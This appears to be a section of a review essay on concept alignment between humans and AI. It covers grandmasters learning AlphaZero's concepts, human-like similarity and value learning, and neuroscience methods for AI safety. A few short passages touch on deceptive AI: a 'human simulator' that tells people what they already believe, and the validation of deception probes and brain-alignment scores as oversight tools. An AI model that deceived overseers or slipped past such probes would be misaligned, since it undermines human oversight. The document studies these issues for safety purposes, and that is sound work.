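Brain data can't show what a concept is if no brain has it, though reverse prediction may help to locate it. People would have to learn the concept to understand it, and Schut and colleagues tested whether people can learn such concepts.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations. For each chess position, the researchers compared the line of play it preferred with weaker lines it had rejected. They assumed that some concept explained the choice and looked for a direction v that satisfied

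v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activity in the preferred line and z⁻ its activity in a weaker one. (When the preferred line avoided something, they reversed the inequality.) Many directions can satisfy this, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves out irrelevant information.

They then filtered the candidates with two tests. A concept counted as teachable if training on examples of it helped an earlier version of AlphaZero choose the right moves in new positions. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. A concept counted as novel if it was easier to reconstruct from the network's activity during AlphaZero's own games than from its activity during games between top human players. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

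Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues give the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

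Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 52 afterwards. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could chase it away, then retreated it to the square that the grandmaster had chosen immediately. The detour lured the pawn forward and weakened the defence of the opponent's king, which made a queen sacrifice work several moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying the solutions and two of four afterwards. Another concept involved gaining space instead of winning back material. A grandmaster apparently didn't learn it, and found AlphaZero's move in one of the earlier puzzles but not in a later one.

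All four players improved, but the experiment had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and the later puzzles may have been easier. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. The scores may understate what the players learned, because players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then picked another.

This is still reasonable evidence that people can learn some concepts first found by a machine. It is much weaker evidence about the candidates that failed the teachability test, though many of those may have applied to only a single position. Chess also makes teaching and checking unusually easy. A grandmaster who doubts a new idea can try it in a game, and the result will be clear. An overseer who learned a concept from an AI's examples might have no independent way to check whether a plan based on it was safe.

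### Are networks' concepts wholly alien?

The strongest evidence that not everything inside a language model is incomprehensibly alien comes from everyday objects. People could make sense of nearly all the dimensions that vision models share most widely, and the language model Llama 3.1 represents objects as similar in roughly the way people do. If everything inside a language model were alien, we would expect almost no such agreement.

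AligNet gives an even stronger reason for optimism, because a linear transformation of an existing model's output was enough to bring its odd-one-out choices close to the human ceiling. The output therefore already contained most of the information needed to group objects as people do. In terms of the two reporters, translating the model's concepts of everyday objects into human ones appears to be simple.

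All of these models learned from human-made data, so the evidence is less relevant to a system that learned mainly from its own experience, as AlphaZero did.

### Learning what people value

Several researchers argue that shared concepts would also help AI systems learn human values. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that people and AI systems must align their concepts before trying to align their values. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives a detailed analysis of inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers what a person wants by watching what the person does. The AI can badly misjudge what the person wants if it assumes that the person sees the situation as it does.

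In their example, Alice wants coffee and can get it at a bakery or a fast-food restaurant. Anyone can reach the restaurant, but she can reach the bakery only by cutting through an unlocked building. She goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows about the unlocked building will conclude that she prefers fast food. Suppose instead that the observer starts with a 50 per cent chance that she prefers the bakery and, independently, a 50 per cent chance that she knows the way through. She would go to the restaurant if she preferred it (probability 0.5), or if she preferred the bakery but didn't know the way (0.25). After seeing her go there, the observer should give a probability of 0.25/0.75, or one third, that she prefers the bakery.

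Rane and colleagues also derived a limit on how much performance the AI can lose by ignoring such differences. The limit is

γ × R × D / (1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest reward, D measures how far the person's understanding of the situation differs from reality, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the limit by 110. This is a worst case, so the loss will often be much smaller, but mistakes about concepts can become very costly when an AI plans far ahead.

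In simulated mazes, a model that inferred only a person's preferences assigned high confidence to the wrong ones when the person didn't know about the shortcuts. A model that also inferred the person's understanding of the maze got the preferences right. When 100 people watched the same routes, their judgements were closer to the second model's. But the mazes were simple, and the researchers had chosen in advance the two ways of understanding them that the model would consider. Nobody can list all the ways a person might see a situation outside a maze.

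*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested a more general link. People rated the morality of 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at a post office, and judged how similar the actions were to each other. The researchers also obtained similarities from a range of language models. They gave each set of similarities to a simple learning program, which received feedback on 25 actions and then had to choose among the other 25.

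Similarity matters here because the program predicts the value of a new action from the values of similar ones. In the simplest case, it has learned the values of two actions, y₁ and y₂. If the new action has similarity c to each of them, and they have similarity s to each other, the prediction is

c × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + s).

Suppose people rate two kinds of theft at 30 points below neutral, and s is 0.5. If the program represents shoplifting as similar to both, with c at 0.75, it predicts −30 for shoplifting. If c is only 0.15, the program predicts −6, which rates shoplifting as nearly harmless.

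The more human-like a language model's similarities were, the more moral the program's choices among the new actions were on average (a rank correlation of 0.63), and the fewer immoral actions it chose (−0.69). Gradually replacing a model's similarities with human ones also improved the results, which suggests that the similarities themselves made the difference. When Wynn and colleagues instead rewarded the program for choosing actions with longer descriptions, human similarities were no longer the best, so their advantage doesn't extend to every task.

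The evidence for safer behaviour during learning was weaker. For morality, models with more human-like similarities earned higher average ratings in that phase, but did not choose fewer immoral actions (a correlation of 0.14). In simulations, using similarities that matched people's too poorly was worse than using none. When nine large language models chose the actions themselves, the human-likeness of their similarities had a correlation of only 0.1 with average reward. Most of these models almost never chose an immoral action, so there was little room to improve.

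The study also covered nine other ratings, including fairness, honesty and how difficult an action would be. Human-like similarities did not help the program predict difficulty for new actions. This result resembles Yudkowsky's point about "easy to understand", but supports it only weakly, because human-like similarities did help with enjoyability, which also depends on the person judging. Wynn and colleagues suspect that people differ too much in what they find difficult.

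These results concern whether an AI can learn our concepts and values, which it could do without using the same concepts to model the rest of the world. A commenter on Wentworth's essay argues that any system that predicts people well will probably represent human values somewhere, because what people do depends on them, but that representing those values doesn't make the system hold them. A human simulator, which is an extreme case, would need an excellent model of human concepts and would use it to tell people what they already believed.

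### What overseers can use now

Mineault and colleagues evaluate eight ways in which neuroscience might make AI safer, including simulating whole brains and inferring the brain's goals. The most immediately useful is to study networks with methods that neuroscientists developed for brains, which doesn't require the network to resemble a brain. An experimenter has far better access to a network than to a brain, and can record every activation without noise, change any of them and run the same input again. For example, researchers found units in a vision network that seemed to detect curves. They showed the network curves with different angles and amounts of bend, much as neuroscientists test cells in visual cortex. Then they built a circuit by hand based on their explanation of how the units worked, and it reproduced the main results.

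Training on human judgements is also a sound way to make a network's visual categories more like people's. AligNet's gains on new tasks support this, and Mineault and colleagues describe similar gains from training networks to attend to the parts of an image that people consider important. There is less evidence for training on brain recordings. It has improved how speech models handle meaning, but Mineault and colleagues knew of no clear demonstration that it helps with a safety problem.

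Cost is another obstacle. Mineault and colleagues cite estimates that speech conveys about 39 bits of information per second, and many other kinds of behaviour at most 10. The best results they list for brain recordings are about 13 bits per second with implanted electrodes and 7 with fMRI. Asking people is therefore usually cheaper than scanning them. Recordings might be worth the expense for things people can't or won't report, such as malice or an intention to deceive, but someone would first have to show that the recordings reveal them.

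A more human-like system is not necessarily safer. People deceive each other and fight wars, so Mineault and colleagues recommend copying selected properties of the brain, such as its robust perception, rather than the whole brain.

A brain-alignment score is most useful as a reason to investigate. If a network's score fell sharply after a change in training, its developers could look for the images or concepts responsible. The score should not count as evidence that a probe for deception works. To show that a probe works, developers need cases where they know the truth and where an honest answer differs from a convincing one. They also need to change the activity the probe reads and check that the system's behaviour changes as expected.
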